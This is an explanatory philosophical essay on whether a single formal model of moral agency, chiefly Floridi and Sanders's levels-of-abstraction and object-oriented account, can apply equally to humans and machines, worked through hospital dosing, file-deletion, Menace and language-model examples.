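# Whether One Formal Model of Moral Agency Can Cover Both Humans and Machines

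## What it would mean for one model to cover humans and machines

A neutral model of moral agency is a formal account of moral action whose definitions do not mention what kind of thing the agent is. Such a model has to handle both versions of the following case. A doctor prescribes 2 milligrams of morphine for a hospital patient, who receives 20 and dies. In one version, a nurse misplaced the decimal point when she set the infusion pump. In the other, no nurse took part, and a program that reads prescriptions and sets the pump made the same mistake. The drug, the dose and the death are the same in both versions, but does the same moral analysis fit both?

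Philosophers and computer scientists have tried several kinds of model. The best known comes from *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), in which the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders used tools from software specification. Other researchers write equations for how a harm depends on what an agent did and believed, and logicians have built languages for statements such as "the agent sees to it that the dose is 20 milligrams". Critics reply that a vocabulary that cannot express the difference between a nurse and a program may hide what matters morally about that difference.

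Floridi and Sanders call anything that can perform actions for good or evil a moral agent, and anything that others can act upon for good or evil a moral patient. The person in the hospital bed is a moral patient, and nobody doubts that the nurse is a moral agent. Philosophers disagree about the program because many of them require more than this of a moral agent, such as understanding, free choice or fitness for blame.

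A model is formal when its author fixes in advance which variables describe a situation, which values each can take, and which rules lead from those values to a conclusion. Two people who feed in the same facts must then get the same answer. A toy version for the hospital needs only the prescribed dose *p* and the delivered dose *d*. The relative error is

*e* = |*d* − *p*| / *p*

and a delivery counts as bad when *e* is greater than some tolerance *t*. For the fatal dose, *e* = |20 − 2| / 2 = 9, an overshoot of 900 per cent. The toy is neutral, since neither the variables nor the rule mention a nurse or a program, and swapping one for the other changes nothing in the calculation.

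### Three senses of "cover"

The claim that one model covers both the nurse and the program may mean only that the same variables describe what each did (a shared description). A stronger claim is that the same rule determines whether each action was good or bad (a shared standard). A third is that the nurse and the program deserve praise or blame under the same conditions (shared conditions of responsibility). These claims are easy to confuse, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

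One model can describe both humans and machines even if they are held to different standards. Suppose the hospital lets nurses depart from a prescribed dose by 10 per cent, because they can see whether the patient is in pain, but allows the program only 2 per cent. If each delivers 2.1 milligrams instead of 2, both are off by 5 per cent, but only the nurse has acted properly.

People may already hold humans and machines to different standards of explanation. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a suggestion by Zerilli and colleagues that people demand a high level of explanation from machines, although human decision-makers sometimes fall short of it. If so, a bank clerk and a scoring program could give equally thin reasons for refusing the same loan and be judged differently. Whether or not this double standard is defensible, people can hold it without contradiction,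 so agreeing on how to describe humans and machines does not settle what standard to apply to each.

The hospital's rule now names the kind of agent, but it could keep its two tolerances and remain neutral by granting the 10 per cent margin to any agent that has examined the patient. The nurse would get the margin because she examined the patient, and a program that did so with suitable sensors would get it too. A neutral model can therefore return different verdicts on a human and a machine, as long as the difference comes from a variable rather than a label for the kind of agent. It is much harder to say whether suitable variables exist for everything that matters about people.

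Questions of responsibility remain even when the standard is agreed. An error of 9 exceeds any reasonable tolerance, so the fatal delivery is bad whether the nurse or the program made it. But before blaming the nurse, we would want to know whether the prescription was legible, whether she was at the end of a double shift, and whether she had a chance to check. It seems odd to ask for the same excuses from the program, and we look instead to whoever built it, bought it or left it running unattended. Humans can also cause a bad delivery without being blameworthy, as when a toddler wanders into the ward and turns the dial to 20.

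Floridi and Sanders build their account on this gap, separating the morality of an agent's actions from its responsibility for them. They conclude that there can be moral agents without free will, mental states or responsibility. Other writers adopted their method and pointed out questions it leaves open. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction (choices of which variables to observe) to show differences between computers and human moral agents, and asks whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. The philosopher Philip Brey (2014) avoids even the word "agent" and offers an alternative to attributing moral agency to artefacts. He studies networks of people and things, and calls any component with moral implications a "moral factor". In his terms, the program would be a moral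 factor in the death.

Shared conditions of responsibility also don't imply a shared standard. A surgeon and a passer-by who gives first aid may both deserve blame only if they could have known and done better, yet people expect far more skill from the surgeon. Both of the stronger claims do require a shared description, because nobody could state a common standard or a common excuse without common variables. Showing that some vocabulary fits both humans and machines is therefore evidence for the weakest of the three claims, and the other two need further argument.

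### The classes of agents and patients

Whether the program counts as a moral agent depends on where the boundary of the class of moral agents lies. Floridi and Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (reprinted 2011), define *A* as the class of all entities that can in principle be sources of moral action, and *P* as the class of all entities that can in principle receive it. *A* and *P* can stand in five logical relations.

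| Relation | What it implies | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| *A* equals *P* | Every agent is a patient and every patient is an agent | Kant and much traditional ethics |
| *A* lies inside *P* | Every agent is a patient, but some patients cannot act morally | Animal and environmental ethics |
| *P* lies inside *A* | Every patient is an agent, but some agents are not patients | Persons together with an unaffectable god |
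| *A* and *P* partly overlap | Some entities are both, some only agents, some only patients | The same god, with animals added |
| *A* and *P* are disjoint | No entity is both an agent and a patient | Nobody's considered view |

Floridi and Sanders dismiss the disjoint case as utterly unrealistic. They are nearly as dismissive of the two relations that require a pure agent, one that could not be a patient even in principle. Such an agent would resemble Aristotle's God, who affects the world but is not affected by anything, and they find it unclear how it could help guide human conduct.

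That argument depends on what it takes to be a moral patient. If being affected is enough, only something supernatural could fail to qualify. But the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1974, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002), that only things with interests can have moral standing. On that view, if the infusion program has no interests but still counts as a moral agent, it is a pure agent with nothing supernatural about it, and the relations that Floridi and Sanders set aside have to be considered again. Floridi himself can avoid this result because his wider theory, information ethics, treats everything that exists as a moral patient, a position that Brey (2008) calls radical. Someone who accepts that programs do harm but doubts that anyone can wrong a program cannot give the same reply.

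For much of its history, Western ethics treated moral agents and moral patients as one class, and Kant supplied the most influential reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, he held that rational beings have dignity because they can set ends through practical reasoning, and that others may treat beings without this capacity as mere means. Jeremy Fix, a contemporary Kantian, argues in *The Unity of the Moral Domain* that practical reason makes beings both agents and patients. It makes them agents because a moral command applies only to beings that can act from an understanding of it, and patients because the command protects other beings' exercise of practical reason.

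Contract theories reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. If morality consists of rules that people agree to for mutual benefit, those who cannot take part in the agreement have no direct claim under it. The American philosopher Tom Regan, a critic of this view, explains in an essay reproduced in Animals Voice's *Animal Nations* that it makes my duty not to hurt your dog a duty to the people who care about the dog. Kant's objection to cruelty towards dogs was also indirect, since he feared that such cruelty would harden a person towards other humans.

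Infants cannot act on moral principles, yet hardly anyone concludes that they cannot be wronged. This is a problem for treating moral agents and moral patients as the same class. Fix replies that humans have practical reason from birth in an undeveloped state. Having it makes infants moral patients from the start, but they become agents only once it has developed sufficiently. This explanation doesn't extend to cats, so he grounds the status of other animals in their having a will of some kind. On his account, he can wrong his cat even though the cat cannot wrong him.

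Environmental ethics, which became an academic discipline in the early 1970s, extended *P* much further. The Australian philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last human alive destroying every other living thing. The act harms no human interests but still seems wrong, so Routley inferred that natural things have value of their own. Regan extended to animals the respect that Kant had reserved for moral agents. In the National Humanities Center's *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011), he gives an equal right to respectful treatment to every "subject-of-a-life", a being with features such as beliefs, desires, memory and a sense of its future, whether or not it is a moral agent. Paul Taylor included all living things, including micro-organisms, and J. Baird Callicott once located intrinsic value in the biotic community as a whole.

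These theories lengthened the list of those whom humans could wrong, but they added no members to *A*. The duties in them fall on humans because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* observes, only humans can reason about ethical matters, so far as anyone knows. A river might gain a claim against polluters without anyone supposing it had obligations.

Business ethics did move that other boundary, by treating partnerships, governments and companies as agents. On this approach, we can hold a firm directly to account for poisoning a river without first finding the manager who opened the valve. The extension was cautious because a company still consists of people, and anyone uneasy about blaming the company itself could trace its action back to an identifiable group of them. This is harder with a program that sets doses without anyone directing each step, because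 the group behind it may include no one who chose the dose. Floridi and Sanders accept this result and let *A* include artificial agents, organisations and even animals.

### "Agent" in computing and in philosophy

Part of the resistance to this step comes from the word "agent", which philosophers and AI researchers use differently. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal 2026) reports how they compared their uses at a May 2026 symposium organised by the Canadian research consortium IVADO. In computing, an agent is typically a system that uses tools and current information to pursue goals somebody else has assigned. Philosophers usually expect an agent to pursue ends of its own, and many also think of agents as members of a moral and political community. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, who drew the contrast, granted that current systems interact with their surroundings and adapt to them, but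 he thought they lacked self-direction.

Some philosophical definitions go further and include responsibility. In a passage reproduced in *Introduction to Part One*, Regan defines moral agents as individuals who can use impartial moral principles to decide what they ought to do and then freely choose whether to do it. He adds that these abilities make it fair to hold them accountable. An engineer who says that "the agent set the dose" is not claiming that the program has these abilities or is accountable. A philosopher who takes "agent" in Regan's sense will object, and the two may argue even though they agree about what the program did.

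At the symposium, Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, proposed dividing the concept of agency into three levels. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on those states and revise them for reasons. An infusion program that adjusts the pump to keep a drug near its target level, and learns from each patient, would plausibly have minimal agency. That would not show that the program wants the patient to live, let alone that it can consider whether it should. Sebo linked questions of moral status and responsibility to intentional and rational agency.

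Not everyone accepts that machines reach even the minimal level. Facal reports Xabier Barandiaran's view that genuine agents maintain themselves by interacting with their environment and that outcomes matter to them, which he thinks is true of organisms but not of current AI. Anandi Hattiangadi denied that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are agents in any meaningful sense, since in her view they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in text. Other speakers emphasized that designers choose a machine's goals. Sebo urged caution here because biology and upbringing shape human goals too, so a test that disqualifies machines because their goals have outside influences might also disqualify people. His point weakens the argument from assigned goals but not Barandiaran's argument, which is about whether outcomes matter to the system.

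Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, traced many of these disputes to poor translation and asked researchers to state how they define and measure "agency" in each setting. Researchers who build neutral models do this by listing the conditions for being an agent and leaving readers to check whether a given nurse or program meets them. But a philosopher can grant every condition on the list and still object that the list doesn't capture what she meant by an agent.

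## Moral action modelled as messages between objects

In object-oriented programming, programmers start from the things a program deals with, such as customers, windows or bank accounts, and give each its own data and behaviour. Before that, they thought of a program mainly as a procedure that takes in data, works through it step by step and produces a result. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* (2002), Floridi bases his model of moral action on the object-oriented approach and introduces it with a chess pawn.

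In chess, a pawn is defined by some data (its colour and its square) and three rules of behaviour. A pawn moves forward one square at a time, or two on its first move. It captures diagonally. When it reaches the far side of the board, it turns into any piece except a king. If a pawn goes missing, the players can put a cork on its square and carry on, because the pawn's material and shape do not matter to the game.

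A package of data and behaviours like this is called an object, and its behaviours are called methods. A message, usually from another object, triggers a method. A class describes what a group of objects have in common, and it inherits features from the broader class above it. In chess, for example, players can capture any piece except the king, so they can capture any pawn. Encapsulation means that other objects can reach an object's data only through its methods. The part of a chess program that draws the board can request a pawn's square without access to how the pawn stores it.

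Floridi describes people in the same terms. Depending on the level of abstraction, a woman called Mary is a person, an animal or a physical body. At a level with very few variables, she is an information object, a package of data and methods, like the pawn, though he doesn't claim that she is only that.

### The seven components

In this model, a moral action is a series of messages *M* that an agent *a* starts and that changes the state of a patient *p*. The effect of the messages depends partly on the patient's own methods. For example, an insult in Finnish has little effect on someone who knows no Finnish.

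The other four components describe what the agent brings to the action and where it happens. One is the agent's shell, a term Floridi took from operating systems, where it means the layer between the system and its users. The shell contains the agent's moral values, prejudices, habits, likes and dislikes, phobias, moral beliefs acquired through education, and memories of earlier moral experiences. It shapes what the agent does by filtering the facts that reach it. The agent may know only part of its shell and control even less. Floridi treats the facts the agent has access to as a separate component, called factual information.

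The "infosphere" is the general environment, made up of all information objects and their relations. For a human agent, it includes a culture, a family, a bank balance and a job. The "envelope" is the small region of space and time in which the action takes place. The term comes from robotics, where it means the space that a robot's moving parts can reach.

Floridi adds that a message rarely stops at its first target. He compares it to a vector with a direction and a force. The message passes from object to object, mostly outside the sender's control, and gradually weakens. For example, an abused child may grow up to abuse others. The effects can also return to the agent, as when someone lies so often that lying becomes a habit. In principle, any of the seven components can be a patient.

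### Evil as damage to the patient

Floridi and Sanders, in *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001), had already put the core of the model into a formula:

∃*a* ∃*p* *M*(*a*, *p*)

In words, there is an agent *a* and a patient *p* such that *a* does *M* to *p*. The formula leaves open whether *M* is good or bad, so they separately define an evil action as one or more messages that damage, or can damage, the patient's welfare severely and unnecessarily. They understand welfare in terms of the patient's data and methods, and they prefer "damage" to "harm" because "harm" suggests a patient with a nervous system. The most severe damage is annihilation. They also offer a shorter definition, "any patient-unfriendly message", but it doesn't require the damage to be severe or unnecessary, so even a mild snub would count as evil.

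The longer definition requires an evil action to have a patient that it damages or could damage, and a source, even if that source is spread over so many agents that nobody can identify it. The definition does not mention the agent's intentions. Floridi and Sanders call actions evil in the primary sense, and agents evil only derivatively, when they are a regular source of evil actions.

Philosophers have traditionally divided evils into moral evil, such as war and torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. Floridi and Sanders describe a monitor that reboots during an operation because its software clashes with other programs, putting the patient at greater risk. They think neither label fits, so they add a third, artificial evil, for evil that comes from things people have made.

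One objection is that artificial evil is only indirect moral evil, since people built the monitor. Floridi and Sanders accept this for things like traffic and pollution, which depend directly on what people do. But when a program senses its surroundings and pursues goals without anyone's direct intervention, they compare its maker to a parent, who may share some blame for a child's misdeeds but does not normally answer for them. They conclude that there can be evil actions for which no agent is to blame. The comparison is less persuasive for a program that follows a rule somebody typed in. The definition of an evil action does not depend on where the agent came from, but classifying the evil as "artificial" does.

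### One deletion, two agents

Suppose Tom, a historian, keeps his interviews with retired miners in a folder on a university server. It is the only copy, and nobody has opened it for 14 months. One night the disk is 97 per cent full, and Nadia, a technician, deletes the folder to make room. In a second version, Nadia is on holiday and a clean-up program deletes the folder. Once the disk is more than 95 per cent full, the program removes any folder that nobody has opened for 12 months.

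| Component | The technician | The program |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Nadia | The clean-up program |
| Patient | The folder and, through it, Tom | The same |
| Action | A delete command and a confirmation | A delete command |
| Shell | Her belief that old folders are usually rubbish, her training to ask before discarding other people's work, her memory of complaints about a full disk | The 12-month rule, a list of protected folders, a log of earlier deletions |
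| Factual information | The disk is 97 per cent full, and nobody has opened the folder for 14 months | The same two figures |
| Infosphere | The university, its storage policy, its staff and their files | The same |
| Envelope | The server on that night | The same |

The damage is severe because the whole folder is gone. It is also unnecessary if Nadia or the program could have freed the same space by moving the folder to cheaper storage. Both deletions are therefore equally evil in Floridi and Sanders's sense. Any moral difference the model can record has to come from the agent or its shell, since the other rows are practically identical.

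The verdict depends on a judgement that the interviews were worth keeping. Floridi and Sanders admit this. A program that deletes useful data does something bad, they observe, while one that clears away data nobody can reach does something good, although both free up storage. They propose that people first rank the possible states of a system from better to worse. They call the ranking an entropy ordering, with higher entropy meaning a worse state. Write *s* → *s*′ for a change that an action can produce, and *s* < *s*′ when *s*′ is worse than *s*. The definitions are then:

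- an action is good if no change *s* → *s*′ that it can produce has *s* < *s*′;
- an action is evil if at least one such change has *s* < *s*′.

Once people have agreed on the ranking, they can settle whether an action is good or evil by proof or counterexample. Suppose they rank the loss of an only copy as worse than a full disk. The clean-up rule is then evil, even if the program has never run on a disk containing an only copy, because it would destroy one on some possible disk. A programmer can remove that counterexample by adding a step that checks for a second copy and skips the folder if there is none.

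This test suits the program better than it suits Nadia. A programmer can work out from the code what the program would do on any disk, but nobody has a comparable account of what Nadia would do. We can still apply the test to what she did that night, treating it as a single change of state, and get the same answer. But her result covers only that one deletion, while the program's covers every deletion it could carry out.

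### Whether the shell is neutral

The shell looks like the least neutral part of the model. Nadia could have every item on Floridi's list. The program has a rule and a log, which we might call its values and its memories, but it is less clear what would count as a phobia. Suppose it crashed while deleting a spreadsheet, and its maintainers made it skip all spreadsheets. They later fixed the fault but forgot to remove the exception. The program then has a phobia if a phobia is any stored tendency to avoid something more than the danger warrants, but presumably not if a phobia requires fear.

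The term "moral education" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean any process in which outside correction changes later behaviour, in which case a program that learns from users' complaints would have received moral education. It could also mean coming to understand why other people's work matters.

If we read everything on the list as stored tendencies and records, the shell is neutral between humans and machines, but Nadia's entry no longer records whether she was afraid or understood anything. If we keep the psychological meanings, most of the program's shell is blank. The model still works, since a person without phobias also has a blank there. But Floridi thinks the shell contributes substantially to an agent's behaviour, so something else would have to make that contribution in the program's case.

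An earlier version of the model suggests that Floridi first drew up the list with conscious agents in mind. In *Does Information Have a Moral Worth in Itself?*, Floridi (1999) set out the model as a diagram of classes. Moral agents there have freedom, rationality, information and power, each with a value above 0 and no higher than 1, and a "fully conscious" attribute fixed at "yes". Human beings form a separate class, with all four values below 1. He also wrote that only objects capable of intentional states (states that are about something, such as beliefs and aims) can act as moral agents.

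By 2002 Floridi presented consciousness and freedom as common requirements of other ethical theories, and he held that software can play the role of a moral agent. Yet the contents of the shell had hardly changed. They still included phobias, and he had added emotional inclinations.

The 1999 class of moral agents is also formally neutral. Its definition doesn't specify what kind of thing an agent must be, so a conscious program with enough freedom and rationality would belong to it. But if no existing program is conscious, the class contains none of them, so a formally neutral model can still cover only humans in practice. Floridi extended his model to machines by relaxing a condition that was already neutral.

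### What encapsulation hides

Seen from outside, Nadia and the program do much the same thing. Each receives the information that the disk is nearly full and responds by deleting the folder. The steps in between, whether a moment of doubt about Tom's plans or a comparison of two dates, happen inside the object. People who disagree about whether to treat Nadia and the program alike mostly disagree about what happens inside.

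Floridi notes that if we remove enough observables, we can no longer tell two sources apart. His example is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer. If we leave out the differences between Nadia and the program before we compare them, we can't claim to have discovered that they are alike.

This does not affect the definition of an evil action, which depends only on the damage to the patient. Tom has lost the same interviews no matter who deleted them. What is inside the agent becomes relevant when Tom asks whether Nadia knew it was the only copy.

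Encapsulation is a limited obstacle to that question. It blocks access only where an object offers no suitable method, and a modeller can add a method that reports what the agent knew. Nadia can answer Tom, and the program can return a record of whether it looked for a second copy. Floridi also describes the shell separately, though he regards it as part of the agent, so some of the agent's inside is already visible. The shells differ in one respect, since Nadia has only partial access to her own prejudices, while the program's maintainers can print out its rules and change them quickly.

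A harder problem remains if both reports match. Suppose Nadia says she knew it was the only copy, and the program's log also contains the entry "only copy: yes". The model records both with one variable, set to the same value. A philosopher who thinks that Nadia knew something and the program merely stored something would want two variables. Object-oriented modelling allows a second variable but doesn't determine whether one is enough.

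### The worth of information objects

The table names both the folder and Tom as patients. Floridi accepts the folder as a patient, though many people would hesitate to. He holds that everything that exists has some intrinsic worth (worth that doesn't depend on its use to anyone) simply as an information object, and therefore deserves a little respect. The worth may be tiny, and other moral concerns can override it.

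His main argument returns to Mary, whom he now imagines as born irreversibly brain-dead. Most people would think it wrong to dispose of her organs freely, yet she has never had and never will have the rational freedom in which Kant located moral worth. A Kantian might say that it was logically possible for her to be free, but the same is true of a chicken. Nor is she potentially free, because her condition has removed the potential. And if she would have been free in normal circumstances, it follows only that she would have deserved respect in those circumstances.

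Floridi concludes that respect for Mary must rest on features she actually has. In object-oriented terms, freedom is a local attribute that first appears in the class of persons, while life is an attribute that persons inherit from broader classes. Even a corpse, which has lost life as well, seems to him to deserve some respect, and he cites Hector's body in the *Iliad*. So he moves to broader classes until he reaches the class of information objects, which includes everything.

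Floridi also revises Paul Taylor's argument that all living things have intrinsic value. According to Taylor, a thing has intrinsic value when it has a good of its own, meaning it can be benefited or harmed, and when its flourishing is a good thing. Floridi replaces benefit and harm with enhancement and damage, and flourishing with existence. He concludes that everything that exists has intrinsic value, including a spider, a database and the two giant Buddha statues near Bamiyan in Afghanistan.

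In *There's something about Mary* (2004), the philosopher Kenneth Himma rejects both arguments. He points out that Floridi asserts, but doesn't defend, the premise that the existence of every information object is good. This is a serious gap, since anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt that premise for the same reasons. Being an information object also can't explain why Mary's corpse deserves more respect than a rock, because a rock is an information object too. If we could justify respect for her corpse only by accepting that we also owe respect to rocks, rubbish heaps and nuclear weapons, Himma would sooner give up the duty to the corpse.

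Himma also questions what an information object is. He takes it to be a set of statements that describe a thing, and sets of statements are abstract, like numbers, so nobody can destroy them. When Nadia wipes the folder, the set of statements describing it is unaffected. On this view, nobody could break a duty not to destroy information objects.

Programmers use "object" differently. They create and destroy objects while a program runs, and two pawns of the same class are separate objects. In that sense Nadia did destroy something. This helps Floridi with files, which really are stored data, but it is less clear how it helps with rocks.

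In *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, Brey (2008) agrees that some lifeless things deserve respect but denies that they need intrinsic value to deserve it. For example, we respect other people's property for the sake of its owners. He adds that organisms, rocks and works of art might have value for different reasons, so Floridi cannot simply infer that everything has it. Brey also argues that if we value things purely as information objects, a human being is worth no more than a vat of toxic waste. Floridi can reply that humans have further worth for other reasons, and his 2002 paper does reserve the highest respect for human dignity, but as Brey says, those reasons come from outside the theory.

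Rafael Capurro, a philosopher of information, raises a further objection in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology* (2008). He argues that things have value only through the activity of beings who value them. Floridi's basic laws require agents to avoid, prevent and remove "entropy" in the infosphere and to enrich it, but Capurro gives the practical counterexample that people delete spam and viruses every day and seem right to do so.

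In a published reply, which Capurro quotes at length, Floridi says he uses "entropy" to mean the destruction or impoverishment of what exists, not the entropy of thermodynamics or of Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. He also suggests that valuing something may mean recognising a value that is already there, and asks whether you would have no value if nobody valued you. Capurro responds that value without an evaluator makes no sense, and that if valuing were only recognition, the stock market would be obsolete.

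Floridi's question doesn't show that an unwanted file has value. It is a good question about people, but Capurro had already set people apart as "invaluable". The clarification of "entropy" doesn't deal with spam either, because deleting an email does destroy an information object. The 2002 paper has a better answer, which is that the respect due to an object can give way to weightier concerns, and that only messages can be evil, never objects. The code of a virus would then deserve some minimal respect, but what it does to other files would deserve none. Capurro finds this distinction unclear, and it is unclear for an email, which is both a message and a stored object.

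To isolate his claim, Floridi imagines two worlds that are identical except that a unique database survives in one of them. He thinks the world with the database is very slightly better. Suppose, in the case of the interviews, that Tom is dead and that nobody else knows about them or will ever want them. Deleting them may still seem a pity, but it is hard not to think that another historian might have found them, or that the miners wanted people to hear their stories. If the folder contains random digits instead, the sense of loss largely disappears, even though the digits are just as much an information object. That favours the critics, who trace the value of information to the people it matters to.

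### The model without the claim about worth

The model of action doesn't depend on this claim. Floridi distinguishes the thesis that information objects can be moral agents from the thesis that they can be moral patients, and his 2002 paper defends only the second. If we reject the second, all seven components and the formula *M*(*a*, *p*) remain, but the range of things that *p* can stand for changes. Tom is then the patient, and Nadia's action reaches him through the folder.

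People would also still have familiar duties to protect information. Himma observes that people have strong duties to respect property even though they commonly value it only for what it does for its owners, and information could have the same protection. Brey would even keep the folder as a moral patient, on the ground that its value to Tom is enough for it to deserve respect.

Brey also doubts that object-oriented programming reveals how the world is built. He quotes Bertrand Meyer, an early advocate of the method, who said of data modelling that "Reality is a cousin twice removed". This is a problem for the claim about worth, since a thing can hardly have intrinsic value because of a structure that exists only in somebody's description of it. It is much less of a problem for a model of action, because the table can usefully describe the deletion even if Nadia is not, at bottom, a package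 of data and methods. The model is also compatible with Himma's remark that an information object, being abstract, cannot act, since Nadia is the one who acts and the table only describes her.

Without the claim, though, Floridi no longer has a single measure of damage that applies to every patient. We would first have to decide which patients have a welfare that an action can damage, and the old disagreements about animals, rivers and machines would return. He and Sanders would also have to give up what they call strong artificial evil, the idea that evil can be done to an artificial agent. The clean-up program could still do evil to Tom, but it would be one of the pure agents that Floridi and Sanders set aside, because nobody could do evil to it.

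## What makes something an agent

The formula *M*(*a*, *p*) includes an agent but does not specify what counts as one. Defining an agent as anything that starts a change in its surroundings would include Nadia when she wipes Tom's folder, but also an earthquake that wrecks the server room. Floridi and Sanders want a test that includes people and some programs but excludes earthquakes. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they argue that no such test can give an answer until someone has chosen which features of the thing to observe.

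### Observables and levels of abstraction

In one example, three people are overheard discussing something they call "it". Anne, a collector who might buy it, says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner, who keeps it in a garage. Ben, a hobby tinkerer, says the engine is not the original, the body has new paint and the leather is very worn. Carole, an economist, says the old engine used too much fuel, the market value is stable and spare parts are expensive. They are probably talking about a car, though it could be a motorcycle or even an aeroplane.

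People describing the same thing may pay attention to different variables. A typed variable is a name with the set of values it may take, and an observable is a typed variable with a statement of which feature it stands for. Floridi and Sanders (2004) give the example of traffic lights in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*. In Rome, an observable for the colour of a light needs the values red, amber and green. In Oxford it needs a fourth value, because the lights there show red and amber together for part of the cycle. Someone who builds traffic lights would instead choose wavelength as the observable.

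A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. For example, Anne, Ben and Carole might describe the same object at different levels. Anne's observables cover security, storage and ownership. Ben's cover the condition of the engine, body and interior, and Carole's cover running cost, market value and maintenance cost. If Delia uses all of Anne's and Ben's observables, her level is lower (more concrete) than either of theirs.

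An orderly system can look random at a high level. For example, an observer of a chess game might see which column each piece is in but not which row. To this observer, a rook that moves along its column seems to stay still, bishops and rooks seem to move alike, and captures seem to happen by chance. If a second observer sees only the rows, the two can combine their records to reconstruct the whole game.

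### The three criteria

At a given level, the state of a system is the set of values its observables have at a particular moment. A transition system is a set of states and the transitions between them. A transition is external if it takes input from the environment or produces output, and internal otherwise. Whether a transition is internal or external also depends on the level. If we observe a car's speed but not its accelerator pedal, the car seems to reach 60 miles an hour by itself, so the acceleration is an internal transition. If we also observe the pedal, the acceleration is external.

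For Floridi and Sanders, an agent at a given level of abstraction is a transition system that has:

- interactivity, the ability to respond to a stimulus by changing state;
- autonomy, the ability to change state without a stimulus;
- adaptability, the ability to change the transition rules by which it changes state.

Autonomy here requires much less than it does in most moral philosophy. A system needs only two states and the ability to switch between them without directly responding to its environment. Adaptability is more demanding because the system's interactions must change its rules, so that it seems to learn from experience.

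Floridi and Sanders apply the criteria to a hospital thermostat that monitors patients as well as the air temperature and controls the heater. It is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable, so it is not an agent. A futuristic version that could also revise its own criteria for operating would be an agent. Whether a rock is interactive depends on how it is observed. Someone who watches it for ten seconds from ten metres away won't see it respond to anything, but over a long enough period it visibly erodes.

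### Menace, the matchbox machine

Their most detailed example is Menace, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in which it may have to move. Each contains coloured beads, one colour for each legal move. The operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and puts Menace's nought on the matching square.

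Menace makes at most five moves in a game, and afterwards the operator adjusts the beads in each box it used. If Menace lost, the operator removes one bead of the colour played from that box. If it drew, the operator adds one bead of that colour, and if it won, the operator adds three.

Because the board is symmetrical, there are only three different opening moves: a corner, the middle of a side and the centre. Suppose the opening box contains four beads of each colour, so the chance of a corner opening is 4/12, or 33 per cent. If Menace opens in a corner and wins, the box then has seven corner beads out of 15, and the chance rises to 47 per cent. After a draw it would be 5/13 (38 per cent), and after a loss 3/11 (27 per cent). Four losses in a row from that opening would remove it permanently. The method is crude, since a sound opening loses a bead even when a later blunder caused the defeat,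 but after enough games Menace stops losing.

Whether Menace is an agent depends on how much of this we observe.

| Level | Observables | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | The board at each turn and the result | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tournament | The same for a whole series of games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full system | The series, the beads in every box and the operator's instructions | Yes | Yes | No |

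During a single game, we can't see any change in how Menace chooses its moves. Over a tournament, ordinary statistics show that it now responds differently to the same positions, so its rule seems to have changed. It meets all three criteria only at the tournament level.

At the full-system level, that change of rule disappears. Write *c*(*b*, *m*) for the number of beads that stand for move *m* in the box for board *b*, and *N*(*b*) for the total number of beads in that box. The chance that Menace plays *m* is then

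*P*(*m* | *b*) = *c*(*b*, *m*) / *N*(*b*)

When the bead counts are part of the observed state, Menace follows the same rule in the first game and the hundredth. Wins and losses change only the counts. Floridi and Sanders conclude that, at this level of abstraction, Menace merely follows a fixed rule, so it is not adaptable and not an agent.

They apply the same reasoning to ordinary software. Users could once read a program's code, but most programs now hide it. The user of a spam filter that learns her preferences therefore sees something like the tournament. She sees the filter as an agent, although its programmer sees it as a fixed procedure.

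Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, finds Floridi and Sanders's examples particularly problematic. One difficulty with Menace, a system that plays tic-tac-toe, is that most of its moves come directly after its opponent's, so they look like responses to a stimulus. Floridi and Sanders call it autonomous because an observer of the board can't predict its next move, but an unpredictable move can still be a response to a stimulus.

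Their pendulum example is even odder. They consider a swinging pendulum autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable if we leave out gravity and air resistance. They say it becomes adaptable once we include air resistance, and interactive once we also include the whistling sound it makes. They don't say whether it is still autonomous at that point, but if it is, the pendulum passes a test for agency that was meant to exclude earthquakes. The example also conflicts with their treatment of Menace, which lost its adaptability when we added the variable that explained its behaviour.

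### A language model with a memory file

Suppose Priya uses a program built on a language model to book her travel. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns one text into another, do not change while she uses it. But the program also writes notes in a memory file, which it reads before each task. In March she asks for a train to Leeds, and the program books the cheapest one, with a change at Sheffield. She misses the connection and complains. In May she makes the same request in the same words, and the program books a direct train.

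If Priya sees only her requests and the bookings, the program is interactive, and it is adaptable for the same reason that Menace is at the tournament level. If it also does something unprompted, such as checking fares every morning and rebooking when the price drops, it is autonomous too, and is therefore an agent for her.

An engineer can observe the weights, the memory file *m*, the message *x* and the random numbers *r* that the program uses to choose its words. The output *y* and the updated memory file *m*′ are then

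(*y*, *m*′) = *F*(*m*, *x*, *r*)

The weights and the surrounding code fix the function *F*, which did not change between March and May. Only the memory file changed, as the bead counts did in Menace. The engineer can also see that a timer starts the morning fare check. At this level the program is not adaptable, and it may not be autonomous either, so it is not an agent.

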